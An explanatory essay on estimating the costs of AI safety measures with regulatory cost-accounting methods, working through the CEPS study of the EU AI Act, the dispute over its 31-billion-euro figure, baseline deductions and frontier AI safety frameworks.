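# Measuring the cost of AI safety with the methods of regulatory cost accounting

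## What a safety overhead is and how governments count regulatory costs

A safety overhead is the extra resources, lost performance and delay that a safety measure imposes on an AI developer. The resources are mostly computing power, staff time and money. Developers adopt these measures because a law requires them, because they have publicly promised to, or out of ordinary care for the product. Governments have counted similar costs for decades in industries such as car-making, food and energy to judge whether a rule is worth having. Analysts can apply the same methods to an AI model.

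Cost is a common objection to safety rules. A company tells a legislator that a proposed test is too expensive, or an engineer tells a manager the same about an extra month of checks. Ten million dollars may be a lot or very little, depending on what the developer would have spent anyway, who ends up paying and how much harm the test prevents. To weigh a measure's cost against the harm it avoids, a legislator or manager needs to know the extra cost compared with not having the measure, and who bears it.

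### Where safety adds cost

Larkfield, an invented developer with illustrative figures, spends 200 million dollars training a model. Every two million dollars it spends on safety adds one per cent to that cost.

Costs can arise before training starts. Larkfield collects a huge body of text and filters out material it does not want the model to learn, such as instructions for making pathogens. The filter has to run over the whole collection, people have to check it for mistakes, and it removes some useful biology along with the dangerous kind. After the main training run, Larkfield does alignment fine-tuning, further training that makes the model follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. This requires more computing power, as well as people to write example answers or rate the model's own. Larkfield then runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous abilities or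 behaves in harmful ways. It may also hire outside specialists to attack the model and look for weaknesses.

Once the model is on sale, Larkfield needs safeguards: programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and staff who investigate misuse. Their cost grows with use, because screening each request takes a little computing. Throughout the work, staff also document what they did and report it to managers, customers or an authority.

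The total of Larkfield's payments leaves out two further costs. A developer earns nothing from a finished model while waiting for test results. Making a model safer can also reduce its general capability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.

### Impact assessments and the bodies that check them

Governments estimate the costs of a proposed rule in a regulatory impact assessment, which describes the effects of the rule and its alternatives. Suppose officials are considering a rule that requires developers to test each new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. They first define the problem, which is that a developer might release a dangerous model because most of the harm would fall on other people. They then set a baseline, a description of what would happen without the rule, including the tests developers already run.

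Then they list the options, which always include doing nothing. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) followed this pattern when they prepared cost figures for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission could compare no new rule with a rule for high-risk AI systems only, or a rule for every new AI system on the EU market.

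Officials estimate the costs and benefits of each option. When they express as many of these as possible in money, this is called a cost-benefit analysis. They convert sums that fall in later years into present values, which is called discounting, and compare the options. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, gives a fuller list of steps in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, a study that Andrea Renda and three colleagues wrote for the Commission in 2013. Its steps include asking at the outset whether cost-benefit analysis suits the case and checking at the end how much the result depends on the assumptions.

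In the United States, presidents since Ronald Reagan have required federal agencies to write such an analysis for rules with large economic effects. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the analysis and can send a weak one back. But as CEPS pointed out, this requirement covers only the rules that agencies write. OIRA would not review a bill in Congress to regulate AI developers, or a state law that did the same.

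The European system covers more, because the Commission also assesses its proposals for new laws. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the drafts. According to the European Commission's web page *What it does*, the Board has nine full-time members: a senior official as chair, four other officials and four outside experts. If the Board gives a negative opinion, the draft goes back to its writers. After a second negative opinion, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents can put the proposal to the commissioners for a decision.

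The Commission changed these arrangements on 28 April 2026. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it promised more assessments with a sharper focus, and it put the new approach into effect at once. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objected that only major new laws and substantial revisions now need a full assessment and a formal opinion from the Board. A "targeted" change gets only a lighter assessment and a recommendation, and the Commission itself decides which changes are targeted. In exceptional cases, an urgent proposal can go ahead with no prior assessment.

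Many proposals had already gone without an impact assessment. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law group, cited a count by the European Parliament's research service of 80 legislative proposals since December 2024. Only 18 came with an impact assessment, though another 25 had, or were due to have, a staff paper.

In the United Kingdom, the Regulatory Policy Committee does this checking and rates a department's work as fit for purpose or not. The committee consists of eight independent experts, according to its *Membership* page. In November 2025 it passed an assessment of a duty to tell workers that they may join a union, but asked for stronger evidence and a more systematic appraisal of the options. According to a footnote in the committee's *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* (2025), the rating at this stage rests only on the reasons for acting, the choice of options and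 the case for the preferred one, so a pass does not show that the cost estimate is accurate.

A poor grade does not necessarily stop a rule. The think tank Re:State found that the committee had rated a quarter of departments' impact assessments since 2022 as weak or very weak, with "no repercussions", according to Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*. Re:State's interviewees said that officials often write the assessment of options after deciding to regulate, to justify the decision. An official cost figure for an AI rule therefore needs the same scrutiny as a company's figure.

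### The map of regulatory costs

To avoid leaving costs out, analysts need a list of the kinds that exist. The Commission's list comes from the 2013 study, in which CEPS divided the total cost of a rule into three parts:

Total cost = direct costs + indirect costs + enforcement costs

Direct costs fall on those who must obey the rule. The largest part is usually compliance cost, which is what a regulated firm spends to meet the rule. Substantive compliance cost is the cost of changing the product or process itself, for example by buying new equipment or training staff. Administrative burden is the cost of recording and reporting information. Fees and levies also count as compliance costs. The remaining direct costs are hassle costs, which cover waiting time, delays and the annoyance of overlapping rules.

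Indirect costs fall on people and firms that the rule does not address, usually through changes in price, quality or availability. For example, power companies that must buy emission permits charge aluminium makers more for electricity. CEPS estimated this effect at about 60 euros per tonne of aluminium, or some 45 per cent of the producers' regulatory costs. Enforcement costs come from monitoring, inspections, complaints and court cases, and are borne mostly by public authorities.

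The categories have changed slightly since 2013. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) calls substantive compliance costs "adjustment costs" and lists enforcement costs under direct costs, but the total is the same.

Each item on Larkfield's list has a place on the map, on the assumption that a law requires the work:

| Item | What Larkfield pays for or gives up | Place on the map |
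|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Computing, staff checks, useful text lost | Substantive compliance cost, once per model |
| Alignment fine-tuning | Computing, researchers, people who rate answers | Substantive compliance cost, once per model |
| Safety evaluations | Test design, computing, outside testers | Substantive compliance cost for the testing, administrative burden for reporting the results |
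| Safeguards on the deployed model | Screening programs, misuse investigators | Substantive compliance cost, recurring; indirect cost to customers whose harmless requests the safeguards block |
| Documentation | Staff time | Administrative burden |
| Delay | Sales lost or postponed | Hassle cost while Larkfield waits for an authority; indirect cost to customers who wait for the model |

Enforcement has no row because Larkfield does not pay for it directly. It appears in the budget of whichever authority reads Larkfield's reports and inspects its work.

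Delay falls under several categories of regulatory cost, and they are the ones officials measure least. One of these is hassle costs, which the European Commission tells its analysts are poorly defined and left out of most assessments. Renda and colleagues also left them out of their AI figures and concentrated on direct compliance costs. Such a total would omit a month's delay, which may matter more to a company racing its rivals than any bill it pays.

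Their study also used a different kind of product as its unit, an AI system worth 170,000 euros (about 200,000 dollars). Larkfield's model costs a thousand times as much to train. They priced five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The last includes tests against deliberate attacks, which are similar to a safety evaluation. Alignment fine-tuning is not among the five. The map still applies to a model like Larkfield's, but the prices have to be estimated from new evidence.

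Leaving out part of the map can reverse a decision. CEPS gave an invented example of two rules with equal benefits:

| | Direct | Indirect | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | €500 | €2,500 | €4,000 | €7,000 |
| Rule B | €750 | €1,500 | €6,000 | €8,250 |

A is cheaper on direct costs alone. Adding indirect costs makes B cheaper, at 2,250 euros against A's 3,000, and adding enforcement costs makes A cheaper again. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide whether developers should test their own models and report the results or a public laboratory should do the testing. Using a public laboratory costs developers less, but taxpayers pay for the laboratory.

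All the categories rest on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up, which is easy to get wrong. CEPS retold an experiment in which Paul Ferraro and Laura Taylor asked 192 economists at a 2005 conference what it would cost to see an Eric Clapton concert. You have a free ticket that you cannot resell, and Bob Dylan plays the same night. A Dylan ticket costs 40 dollars, and you would pay up to 50. Seeing Clapton therefore costs you 10 dollars, the net enjoyment you forgo by missing Dylan. About 22 per cent of the economists chose that answer, fewer than chose any of the three wrong ones.

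Larkfield could make a similar mistake by treating safety evaluations as free because it runs them on its own computers and receives no bill. Those computers could have served paying customers during those hours, and the value of that work is the cost of the tests. If the computers would otherwise have been idle, the cost is close to the price of the electricity.

### The firm, its customers and society

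How expensive a safety measure is also depends on who is paying. Suppose one costs Larkfield 10 million dollars a year, and Larkfield recovers 4 million by raising its prices. The firm then bears 6 million and its customers 4 million, for a total cost to society of 10 million.

Analysts sometimes add the customers' 4 million to the original 10 and get 14, which counts the 4 million twice. CEPS warned against this with the example of a technical standard that costs car makers a billion euros, half of which they pass on to buyers. The higher price is a transfer, a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another, so it changes who bears the billion without adding to it. The total should, however, include the loss to people who don't buy a car because of the higher price, which is the benefit they would have had from the car minus what they would have paid for it.

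Lost sales can also overstate the cost to society. If Larkfield launches a month late and its customers buy an equally good model from a competitor at the same price, Larkfield may lose millions while society loses very little, since most of the money has gone to another company. If no other model would serve those customers as well, they lose something too. Larkfield's finance director and a legislator can therefore give very different costs for the same measure, and both can be right. The European Commission asks its analysts to report the net effect on society and the effect on each group separately, because a small net cost can hide a heavy loss for one group.

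Much of what AI developers spend on safety is not required by law. If Larkfield runs an evaluation because it publicly promised to, or because its engineers think it wise, the expense is not a compliance cost in the legal sense. The evaluation still takes staff time and computing power, which an analyst can count in the same way as compliance costs. When a government considers letting an industry regulate itself, the Commission's toolbox already has officials count the direct compliance costs and monitoring costs of that option too. The legal distinction matters once a law requires the evaluation, because the law then adds only what Larkfield was not already spending.

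## Adding up compliance costs task by task

To put a price on a legal duty, officials split it into tasks and estimate how long each one takes. The usual method is the Standard Cost Model, which Dutch officials developed to measure the cost of paperwork. Its formula is:

Compliance cost = (time × wage + purchases) × frequency × number of firms

Suppose a law makes five AI developers report their test results to an authority twice a year. Each report takes an employee 40 hours at 100 dollars an hour, and an outside lawyer charges 1,000 dollars to check it. One report costs 5,000 dollars, so each developer spends 10,000 dollars a year and the five together spend 50,000 dollars. To argue that this total is too low, a company has to identify which of the numbers behind it is wrong.

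The Dutch government added up the country's administrative burden in this way. *Frequently asked questions regarding the Standard Cost Model* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2004) puts the total at 16.4 billion euros, which the government planned to cut by a quarter.

Wages and prices are fairly easy to look up. Time is harder to estimate, because a small company may spend three days on a form that a large one completes in an hour. Analysts imagine a "normally efficient business", which does the task competently and at a normal speed, and ask people in the industry how long it would need. This keeps badly run firms from inflating the estimate. The method works well for routine tasks that thousands of firms perform, such as filing a tax return. But only a few companies train the largest AI models, and they invent many of their safety tests as they go, so nobody yet knows what a normal time would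 be.

The Dutch model covered only administrative burden, which is often the smaller part of what a rule costs. Several countries later extended it to all direct compliance costs, including the cost of changing a product. The German federal government developed its version with the Federal Statistical Office and published standard tables. These list a time for each activity, such as holding a meeting or correcting an error, at low, medium or high complexity, so an analyst can estimate the cost of a new rule without timing anyone. If the rule requires new equipment, the analyst adds running and financing costs and spreads the purchase price over the equipment's useful life. After a workshop in Berlin in 2012, the OECD commissioned guidance on these substantive costs for other governments to adapt.

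### Pricing one AI system

Renda and colleagues, a team from CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, used the German version for their 2021 study. They were pricing the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which sets requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Published price guides put a custom-built AI system at 100,000 to 300,000 dollars, and the team's reference system, at 170,000 euros, lies in the middle of that range. The team estimated what each of the five requirements would add:

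| Requirement | Minutes of work | Cost of that work | Extra staff | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | | | €2,763 |
| Record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 6,800 | €3,627 | | | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,400 | €500 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €3,200 | €5,000 | €10,733 |
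| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €12,800 | €5,500 | €29,277 |

The 20,581.5 minutes come to about 343 hours. At 32 euros an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, they cost 10,977 euros. The extra staff, a data officer for one working day in twenty and a data scientist for three, cost 12,800 euros a year. Security testing adds 5,000 euros and software adds 500, though the study's summary table lists the 500 as data. The total of 29,277 euros is 17.2 per cent of the system's value.

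The team published its times, so readers can check each one. It allowed five hours to ensure the quality of the training data, three to make the data broad enough, and about 40 for robustness, including any retraining needed after the tests. Those times may suit a small program that sorts job applications, but Larkfield, which filters a huge body of text, would spend more than five hours just deciding what counts as good quality.

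The security testing estimate is unreliable. Renda and colleagues quoted 5,000 to 10,000 euros for a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. They also listed outside attackers at 200 euros an hour for about 30 hours, which comes to 6,000 euros, but they wrote 5,000. Their total includes only 5,000 euros for security testing. Paying for both at the quoted rates would cost 11,000 to 16,000 euros and raise the total to between 35,277 and 40,277 euros.

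It is also unclear how often a developer has to pay. The team called the 29,277 euros an annual cost but compared it with the one-off price of building a system. If the system stays in use for three years and only the cost of the extra staff recurs each year, the total is 54,877 euros, or 32 per cent of the system's value.

### What an hour of work costs

At a workshop Renda and colleagues held to check their figures, most of the experts said 32 euros an hour was too low for people who work on AI. The team kept the figure, replying that the critics came from richer economies and that an EU average suited an EU-wide law.

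The wage matters a great deal because it enters the sum twice, in the 343 hours of work and in the salaries of the extra staff. Doubling it doubles both:

| Hourly wage | Cost of the work | Extra staff | Purchases | Total | Share of system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €32 | €10,977 | €12,800 | €5,500 | €29,277 | 17.2% |
| €40 | €13,721 | €16,000 | €5,500 | €35,221 | 20.7% |
| €64 | €21,954 | €25,600 | €5,500 | €53,054 | 31.2% |

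The middle row uses the rate that European Commission officials chose in 2025 for a similar calculation, after finding that labour in the sector cost 37.19 euros an hour in 2020. By these later figures, the study's wage was somewhat low even as an EU average.

The table holds the value of the system at 170,000 euros, which is reasonable here because the price guides presumably reflect what developers really earn. The 31 per cent does not carry over to a company that simply pays more, because higher salaries also make the system more expensive to build. If the whole 170,000 euros were salaries and these doubled too, the share would be under 16 per cent. For Larkfield, by contrast, if most of its 200 million dollars goes on computing, higher salaries raise the cost of compliance by a much larger percentage than the cost of the model.

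### Does the cost grow with the system?

Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in exact proportion to the value of an AI system. They treated every 170,000 euros of AI as one "unit" with one set of compliance costs, so a system worth 340,000 euros counts as two units and costs twice as much to make compliant. This let them scale the estimate up to the whole European market, and the totals soon led to a public dispute. They argued that the size of the unit hardly matters, because they had asked experts to judge the cost as a percentage of the system's value.

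The tasks fit this assumption badly. Seventeen per cent of the 200 million dollars for Larkfield's model is about 34 million. The study allows seven minutes for writing down the developer's name and contact details, so Larkfield, whose model counts as a thousand units, would need 7,000 minutes, or nearly 117 hours, to do the same. Reading the law takes about as long for a large model as for a small one. Testing may well take longer for a more capable model, but not necessarily in proportion to the price.

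In *The AI Act*, a paper on small and medium-sized companies, the consultants Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues tested the assumption on a model firm with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenues of 23.2 million euros. When they scaled the cost with the market value of the firm's AI, they got almost 4 million euros, including certification, and work for 70.6 full-time employees, which is more people than the firm has developers. Scaling the cost with the firm's research and development spending instead gave 610,947 euros. When they stopped using proportions and added up software subscriptions and the actual work, they got 301,200 euros and work for fewer than three employees.

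The firm is invented, and Pellegrino and colleagues called for further research to test their model against real companies. But the thirteenfold gap comes almost entirely from the scaling rule, and the first result is hard to believe for any company. The 17 per cent figure is therefore usable, at best, for systems near the reference price. For a model like Larkfield's, which also falls under separate duties for general-purpose models, an analyst has to re-estimate the cost of each task on the list.

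### Certification and quality management

Proving to an outsider that a product meets the requirements is a separate expense from meeting them. Under EU product law, the outsider is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to check products. Renda and colleagues priced two ways of getting its approval. The notified body can examine a single product, or approve the company's procedures and then review each product's documents.

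To have a single product examined, the developer first prepares a technical file. The team based its time estimate on laptops, whose files take 20 working days, or 150 hours, to prepare. At 32 euros an hour, the file costs 4,800 euros. The notified body then spends 16 hours reviewing documents and 19 hours testing the system, both at 400 euros an hour, and 14 hours auditing data and records at 300 euros an hour. It charges 18,200 euros, so the total is 23,000 euros.

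The 23,000 euros is 13.5 per cent of the system's value. The study mistakenly gives this as 13.5 per cent "of the compliance costs", but 23,000 euros is nearly four-fifths of those costs, which are 29,277 euros. The two sums total 52,277 euros, or 31 per cent of the system's value. A product that already needs a certificate for other reasons, such as a medical device, would cost less to examine. The AI part of its examination comes to 16,800 euros, because the developer can share some of the paperwork and testing.

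The team compared its estimate of 23,000 euros with the costs of real certificates. A fast French certificate for IT security costs 25,000 to 35,000 euros, its Dutch counterpart costs 40,000 on average, and the assessment of a laptop costs 24,800. These figures are close enough to make the estimate plausible. However, the cost of testing alone ranged from 100 euros to a million across the products the team looked at, and the experts at the workshop would not endorse the team's average of 10,000. They expected AI to cost more to test as long as there are no common procedures.

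The larger problem with this price estimate is that a developer may not be able to buy such an examination at all. People in the medical device industry told the team that notified bodies seldom if ever examine software in this way. These bodies lack the expertise, nobody can test software exhaustively, and a notified body that misses a dangerous fault may face legal consequences.

The alternative is a quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. For this the team relied mainly on one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a company with 100 employees bringing out one medical device. Of the 11 workshop participants who gave written feedback, six thought his estimates the most realistic. For a company starting from nothing, they are:

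| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Training staff | €1,600 |
| Documenting the system | €3,200 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 |
| Documents for the first product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Review by the notified body | €3,000–7,500 |
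| Total to start | €193,000–330,050 |
| Each year afterwards | €71,400 |

The yearly cost of 71,400 euros consists of 9,000 for an audit and 62,400 for one full-time employee. A company that already has a quality management system pays 117,750 to 174,800 euros to adapt it. Renda and colleagues also counted the full yearly cost for that company, although they wrote that the company would have paid for the employee anyway.

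A company pays most of this expense only once, and a second product needs only its own documents and review. The cost per product is therefore higher for a start-up with one product than for a firm with ten. The team estimated the first-year cost for a company of 50 people at 216,000 to 319,000 euros, which is more than the reference system is worth.

These figures led to an argument in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the draft law, wrote that a small business could face costs of up to 400,000 euros for one product. CEPS, the think tank behind the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this was too high because its own range ended at 330,000 euros, excluding maintenance. Yet the first-year range in its study includes maintenance and ends at 401,450 euros. CEPS's stronger point was that only a company without a quality management system pays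 the full amount.

The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality management system out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have one, so including the cost would be "misleading". Experts interviewed for the CEPS study gave some reason to doubt this, reporting that many companies selling only medical software were having to certify such a system for the first time. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warned readers to treat the Commission's assessment and the CEPS study as separate sources, because the Commission excluded some categories of cost that the study includes.

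### The official figures since 2021

The two documents give very different costs for the same system. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a system worth 170,000 euros, less than a quarter of the study's 29,277 euros. It put the review of documents by a notified body at another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Part of the gap arises because the Commission assigned the cost of human oversight, 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year, to the companies that use a system. It also deducted the cost of work that developers would have done without the law.

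A cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists the 6,000 to 7,000 euros as a one-off payment for each application, whereas Renda and colleagues called their figure annual. The same file contains a negative opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on the assessment.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and had to estimate what companies would save. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reused the 2021 assessment's figure of about 8,000 euros per system for documentation and information duties rather than measuring the costs again. That figure matches the study's 4,390 euros for record-keeping plus 3,627 for information. Officials assumed that lighter duties would cut this cost by a quarter, saving 2,000 euros per system for companies just above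 the size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

The 8,000 euros cannot be on the same basis as the earlier 6,000 to 7,000, because two of the requirements would then cost more than all of them together. Officials most likely used a figure from before the deduction for work that developers would have done anyway. If so, 2,000 euros overstates the saving for a company that already documents its systems well.

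One new item, entering a system in the EU's database of high-risk AI, follows the Standard Cost Model exactly. It takes two and a half hours at 40 euros an hour, or 100 euros. Renda and colleagues had guessed at a registration fee of 200 euros. Both amounts are trivial compared with the other costs.

The officials also estimated how much more companies would pay if the law took effect before the technical standards, which spell out in detail what counts as compliance, were ready. In a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI, 20 per cent expected costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The rest could not say. The officials reported an average rise of 34 per cent. Using the midpoint of each range, and 80 per cent for the top one, gives that average only if the companies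 that could not say are counted as expecting no rise. Excluding them, the average is about 57 per cent.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported in March 2026 that the standards for high-risk systems had been delayed. Until developers know what the standards require, anyone counting compliance tasks, however carefully, has to assume what some of them will be.

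### Items without a price

Some rows in the 2021 study list a task but no cost. Under information for users, Renda and colleagues listed design changes that would make the system's decisions easier to explain. Under robustness, they listed a possible redesign to make results reproducible and possible extra data storage, each followed by a question mark. They left out legal fees because these vary widely between products and fall once a company has adapted. They also did not estimate the cost of computing power, though the robustness tests may lead to retraining.

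An item without a price counts as zero in the total. If redesigning the reference system cost 20,000 euros, including it would raise the cost of compliance by two-thirds. An analyst can add such an item once an engineer has estimated its cost, so the gap comes more from missing evidence than from the formula.

A loss of quality is harder to include in the total. In the Commission's public consultation, some respondents warned that human intervention could make a system's results less accurate, or slow it down when speed matters, such as when avoiding a road accident. Others feared that a duty to make results reproducible would push developers towards very basic techniques. Many respondents were companies with an interest in lighter rules, but the effects they described are possible. A sum of hours and purchases would omit them, because a developer could meet the requirement in the expected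 hours and still end up with a worse product.

The same goes for waiting, which Renda and colleagues called a major opportunity cost. The French security certificate takes around three months to obtain. An analyst using the Standard Cost Model counts the examiner's fee and the hours staff spend preparing the file, but not the sales the developer loses in the meantime.

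## Deciding what would have been spent anyway

Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting every requirement from scratch would cost 29,277 euros for one AI system. Few developers would start from scratch. A company that sells software for sorting job applications probably tests the software already, because customers would complain if it picked the wrong people, and may also keep most of the required records. The baseline should include this work so that an analyst can subtract its cost.

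In the Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2024), Australian officials give the example of a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence. If airports normally put up fences anyway, the rule may cost them nothing extra. The share of a compliance cost that firms would have borne without the rule is the business-as-usual factor:

Incremental cost = total compliance cost × (1 − business-as-usual factor)

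Suppose a law requires tests that cost Larkfield 10 million dollars a year, and Larkfield already spends 6 million on them. The factor is 60 per cent, and the law adds 4 million dollars a year to its costs.

But officials cannot always use today's spending as the baseline. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC case histories* (2020) warns British departments that "do nothing" means what would happen without the measure, which is not necessarily the status quo. If Larkfield's customers are about to demand more testing, its spending might rise to 8 million without any law, and the law would add only 2 million. If a price war is about to push Larkfield into cutting its spending on tests to 3 million, the law would add 7 million.

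### The 31-billion-euro dispute

In 2021 the choice of baseline became part of a public argument over the EU's AI Act. Benjamin Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, announced the Center for Data Innovation's estimate that the Act's cost to the whole economy would reach 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025. The figure made headlines, and the European Commission called the Center's costs largely overstated.

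The 31 billion came from the study by Renda and colleagues. They started with a market forecast that the world would invest 301 billion euros in AI in 2025, and assumed that 22 per cent of this, about 66 billion, would be in the EU. At 170,000 euros per unit, that would buy some 390,000 units of AI, and at 29,277 euros per unit, compliance would cost 11.4 billion. The same calculation for each year from 2021 to 2025 adds up to 31.3 billion. CEPS thought the Center had probably applied the study's 17 per cent directly to the investment forecast, which gives 30.9 billion. Both totals round to 31 billion, but Mueller's figure for 2025 alone is slightly below the study's.

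But Renda and colleagues had gone on to reduce the 11.4 billion twice, and they did the same with a lower market forecast:

| EU compliance cost in 2025 | High forecast | Low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, nothing deducted | €11.4 billion | €5.5 billion |
| After deducting business as usual | €7.3 billion | €3.5 billion |
| If 10% of systems are high-risk | €726 million | €347 million |

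On the high forecast, the bottom row comes to 2.4 billion euros over the five years, about a thirteenth of the Center's total. That figure excludes certification, and Renda and colleagues estimated that having a notified body examine every high-risk system would add 727 million euros in 2025, doubling that year's cost. This estimate has its own baseline, because they assumed that 70 per cent of the products already needed an assessment under other laws and that the AI part would cost less for those products.

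CEPS accused the Center of recompiling its numbers in a misleading way. It objected that the Center had not deducted business-as-usual costs and had included every AI system, when the main requirements applied only to high-risk ones. The second objection affects the total far more, because counting only a tenth of systems divides the cost by ten, while deducting business-as-usual costs divides it by less than 1.6.

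Mueller replied to Tech Monitor that the 10 per cent was arbitrary. By the Center's count, sectors making up 35 per cent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules, and regulators could later add high-risk uses. If 35 per cent of AI systems were high-risk, the cost in 2025 would be 2.5 billion euros after subtracting what companies would have spent anyway. But a sector's share of the economy is a poor guide to how much of its software the law covers. In education, as CEPS pointed out, the draft covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk, which would put the cost between about 360 million and 1.1 billion euros. Nobody had counted the systems, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge its 10 per cent. The 31 billion, however, is the cost of applying the high-risk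 requirements to all AI, which the Commission had not proposed.

### An assumed deduction

The business-as-usual deduction also has a weak basis. Renda and colleagues estimated it from how much data each sector uses, without asking companies which of the required tasks they already performed. They reasoned that data-intensive industries would be accustomed to handling data carefully and obeying data protection law, so they ranked 17 sectors by an index of data intensity from 2016, adjusted for later growth. They gave the top sector, information technology, a preparedness score of 1 and scored the others in proportion. They assumed that a score of 1 would save a company half its compliance costs. Transport scored 0.11, which gave its companies an assumed saving of 5.6 per cent.

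These savings average only 9 per cent across the whole economy. They reach 36 per cent in 2025 because Renda and colleagues raised the scores each year, by 5 per cent in 2021, 10 per cent in 2022, 50 per cent in 2023, 75 per cent in 2024 and 100 per cent in 2025, up to the maximum of 1. Finance started at 0.17 and had the same score as information technology by 2025.

The index measures how much data an industry uses, which may have little to do with whether a bank tests its credit-scoring system for errors. The cap of 50 per cent is also a guess, and halving it would halve the deduction. A survey asking developers about each task on the list would have been a much better source.

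The reasoning is also mistaken. Renda and colleagues attributed the rising scores to companies becoming familiar with their new obligations, and they put the biggest changes after 2022, when they expected the law to take effect. Companies may well learn to comply more cheaply, but without the law they would have had no such obligations to learn about. Only the original 9 per cent is properly business as usual. Deducting that alone leaves 10.4 billion euros in 2025 for all AI systems, or about 1 billion if a tenth of them are high-risk. The rest of the deduction is a forecast of falling compliance costs, which an analyst should state and defend separately.

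### What the deduction does to the benefits

The Commission defended the deduction by arguing that companies have to make their systems robust and accurate anyway to sell them in a competitive market. Mueller answered that if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson replied that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors", according to Tech Monitor.

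Mueller had identified a real limit to the Commission's argument. An analyst who excludes work from a law's costs because companies already do it must also exclude the benefits of that work from the law's benefits. In *Evaluating Costs and Benefits for Regulatory Purposes* (2015), the UK government told departments to estimate both the costs and the benefits to business incrementally. The same reasoning applies to benefits to the public.

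Suppose a law makes five developers run a safety test that costs each of them 10 million dollars and prevents, on average, harm worth 15 million. The effect of the law depends on how many would have run the test without it:

| Developers testing without the law | Tests the law adds | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $50 million | $75 million |
| Three | 2 | $20 million | $30 million |
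| Four | 1 | $10 million | $15 million |

If four developers already test, an opponent could compare the full cost of 50 million with the extra benefit of 15 million and call the law wasteful. A supporter could compare the extra cost of 10 million with the full benefit of 75 million and call it a bargain. Both comparisons use one baseline for costs and another for benefits. When the baseline is the same for both, the benefit is one and a half times the cost in every row. Existing good practice therefore makes the law less important, but does not in itself make the law worse value.

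Two things can change this result. All five developers have to prove that they comply, including the four whose behaviour does not change. If the proof costs each of them 1.5 million dollars, the law costs 17.5 million in the bottom row and prevents 15 million of harm. Mueller's objection is strongest against a law like this, which produces a lot of paperwork and few new tests. But the developer that skips the test may be the most careless of the five. If testing its model prevents 40 million dollars of harm rather than the average 15, the law is worth having even with the paperwork. The Commission's reply about goodwill depends on such companies existing, so an assessment should give evidence that they do.

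The rule also shows why the mistake in the CEPS study matters. When companies learn to comply more cheaply, the public still gets the full benefit of the work, so the analyst should deduct nothing from the benefits. The analyst should make a matching deduction only for the 9 per cent.

### Practices that companies might drop

A supporter of regulation may object that the four careful developers could stop testing one day, and that a law is valuable because it prevents this. The objection is sound, but it changes the law's costs as well as its benefits. If one of the four would have stopped, the correct baseline is three developers, and the law adds two tests at a cost of 20 million dollars, including the 10 million that developer would have saved by stopping. An analyst who counts that test as business as usual when estimating costs cannot also credit the law with preserving it.

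A safety practice can cost a developer less when the law requires it of every developer than when only that developer follows it. A company that spends a month on tests may lose customers to rivals that skip them, and it loses fewer if the rivals must spend the month too. Much of this gain comes at the rivals' expense, so it does little to reduce the cost to society. But it explains why a company might campaign for a law that requires what it already does.

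The main case of this kind in AI is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI research organisation METR, found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic; no law had required them to start.

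The frameworks' contents vary, so a single business-as-usual factor for all safety work would be misleading. All twelve include safeguards for models in use, and eleven include measures to stop theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Nine cover when or how often to run evaluations, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. An analyst would deduct a large share of the cost of a rule on safeguards and a smaller share for a rule on such testing. These counts are only a starting point, because a company can describe a measure in its framework and spend very little on it.

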